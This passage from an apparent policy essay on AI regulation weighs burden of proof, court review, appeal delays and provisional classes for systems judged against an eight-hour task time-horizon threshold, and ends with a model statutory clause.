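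Whether the extra time settles the case depends on how many useful tasks the agency can add. If the estimate for Opus 4.6 stayed at 12 hours, the regulator would need nearly three times as much evidence of the present kind to prove that the model's time horizon is above eight hours. If the estimate fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest of METR's alternative figures, the developer would need about 12 times as much to prove that the horizon is below eight hours. The developer would need more evidence because the suite had few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. Adding longer tasks would reduce the difference.

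When the provisional period expires, the burden of proof decides any case that is still open. If expiry leads to restriction, the developer has a reason to finish the tests quickly, and if it leads to clearance, the agency does. The statute should therefore limit extensions. EPA's reviews of new chemicals often ran past 90 days because companies agreed to suspend the deadline, and repeated extensions could make a provisional classification permanent in the same way.

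### What a court reviews

The agency must apply the standard of proof, but a court reviewing its decision usually asks only whether the conclusion was reasonable. An agency applying the preponderance standard to Opus 4.6 could find the model above the threshold by relying on the 12-hour estimate, or below it by relying on the estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes from private tasks. A court might uphold either finding if the agency explained its choice well.

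After a formal hearing, a US court asks whether substantial evidence supports the agency's findings. For less formal decisions, it asks whether the agency was "arbitrary and capricious", for example because it ignored important data or failed to explain its reasoning. Courts are especially reluctant to overturn scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that told licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of certain nuclear waste would have no significant environmental impact. The Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty, and the Court held that a court reviewing such predictions must generally be "at its most deferential".

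Courts no longer defer in that way on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide the best reading themselves, though a statute can still give an agency the power to define a term within limits.

| Dispute in a time-horizon case | How a US court would probably treat it |
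|---|---|
| Does "system" include a scaffold that a customer adds? | It decides for itself, unless the statute lets the agency define "system" |
| Is METR's curve a sound way to estimate long horizons? | It defers heavily if the agency explains the choice and its uncertainty |
| Is this system above eight hours? | It checks whether the evidence reasonably supports the finding |
| Is eight hours the right line? | It generally leaves the question to the legislature if the number is in the statute |

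The burden of proof affects the third question. Under the regulator's-burden rule, the record must contain enough evidence that a system is above the threshold. Under the precautionary rule, the agency needs only a reasonable explanation of why the developer's evidence did not convince it, which is much easier to defend. Courts will also see few challenges to false clearances, because the developer won't appeal and members of the public may be unable to show the concrete injury that federal courts require.

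### Who benefits from delay

A horizon test takes weeks, while litigation takes months or years. The last column of the table shows how much the longest horizons would grow in each period if they doubled every 3.6 months.

| Stage | Time | Growth in the longest horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon test | 1 to 2 weeks | 4% to 9% |
| ByteDance's gatekeeper case, from designation to the first judgment | About 10 months | About 7 times |
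| EPA's asbestos and methylene chloride rules, from adoption to the appeal ruling | More than 2 years | More than 100 times |
| ByteDance's case, from designation to the Advocate General's opinion | About 3 years | About 1,000 times |

As with chemical reviews, delay hurts the side that carries the burden of proof. Under the precautionary rule, even a developer with a strong case may drop the appeal and spend the money on its next system. Under the regulator's-burden rule, the developer can keep selling the system until the agency proves its case.

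A stay, an order that suspends the agency's decision during the appeal, can reverse this. A developer that wins a stay under the precautionary rule can sell its system for most of the product's commercial life, even if it later loses the appeal. In deciding whether to grant a stay, US judges partly consider who is likely to win and who would suffer irreparable harm, so the publication of weights is a strong reason to refuse one. The statute can set a default for each consequence, such as keeping a ban on publishing weights but allowing hosted use under the provisional duties.

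Most judgments will come too late to affect the system in dispute. They will still matter for later systems if they settle questions about the method, such as how to account for people who fail a timed task. An agency could get those answers sooner by inviting challenges to its protocol as soon as it publishes the rule, before any developer has a product at stake.

Reclassification has to be much faster than an appeal, because a system can change within weeks. After a correction to the protocol, like METR's in March 2026, the agency should recalculate every affected result and reopen any case whose outcome would change, whichever side that helps.

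### A model clause

The following clause puts the burden of proof on developers whose systems meet the compute or screening trigger, and sets preponderance of the evidence as the standard for the final decision. A legislature that prefers another burden or standard can change paragraph 1 or 2 and keep the rest.

1. The developer of a system that meets a trigger must prove that its 50% time horizon is eight hours or less. For any other system, the agency must prove that the horizon is more than eight hours.
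2. The side with the burden must show that its claim is more likely than not to be true.
3. An independent evaluator shall test the system under the protocol in force on the filing date. If the one-sided 95% lower bound is above eight hours, or the upper bound is below eight hours, that result is binding unless a party proves that the test was defective.
4. Each side shall register every official test before it starts. All registered results count, and repeated tests together may not exceed the 5% error limit.
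5. If the bounds do not settle the case, the system enters a provisional class for 120 days. The developer may offer it only from servers that the developer controls, and shall report serious incidents and run the agency's new tasks. The agency may extend the period once, by no more than 60 days.
6. When the period ends, the agency shall decide on the whole record under paragraphs 1 and 2.
7. The developer shall give the agency and any reviewing court its complete test records, under seal where they contain trade secrets. If it refuses, the agency may infer that the records would have hurt its case.
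8. The agency may define "task", "system" and "material change" by rule. A ban on publishing weights stays in force during an appeal.
9. The agency shall reopen a classification if the developer materially changes the system, if a correction to the protocol would change the outcome, or if either side files significant new results.
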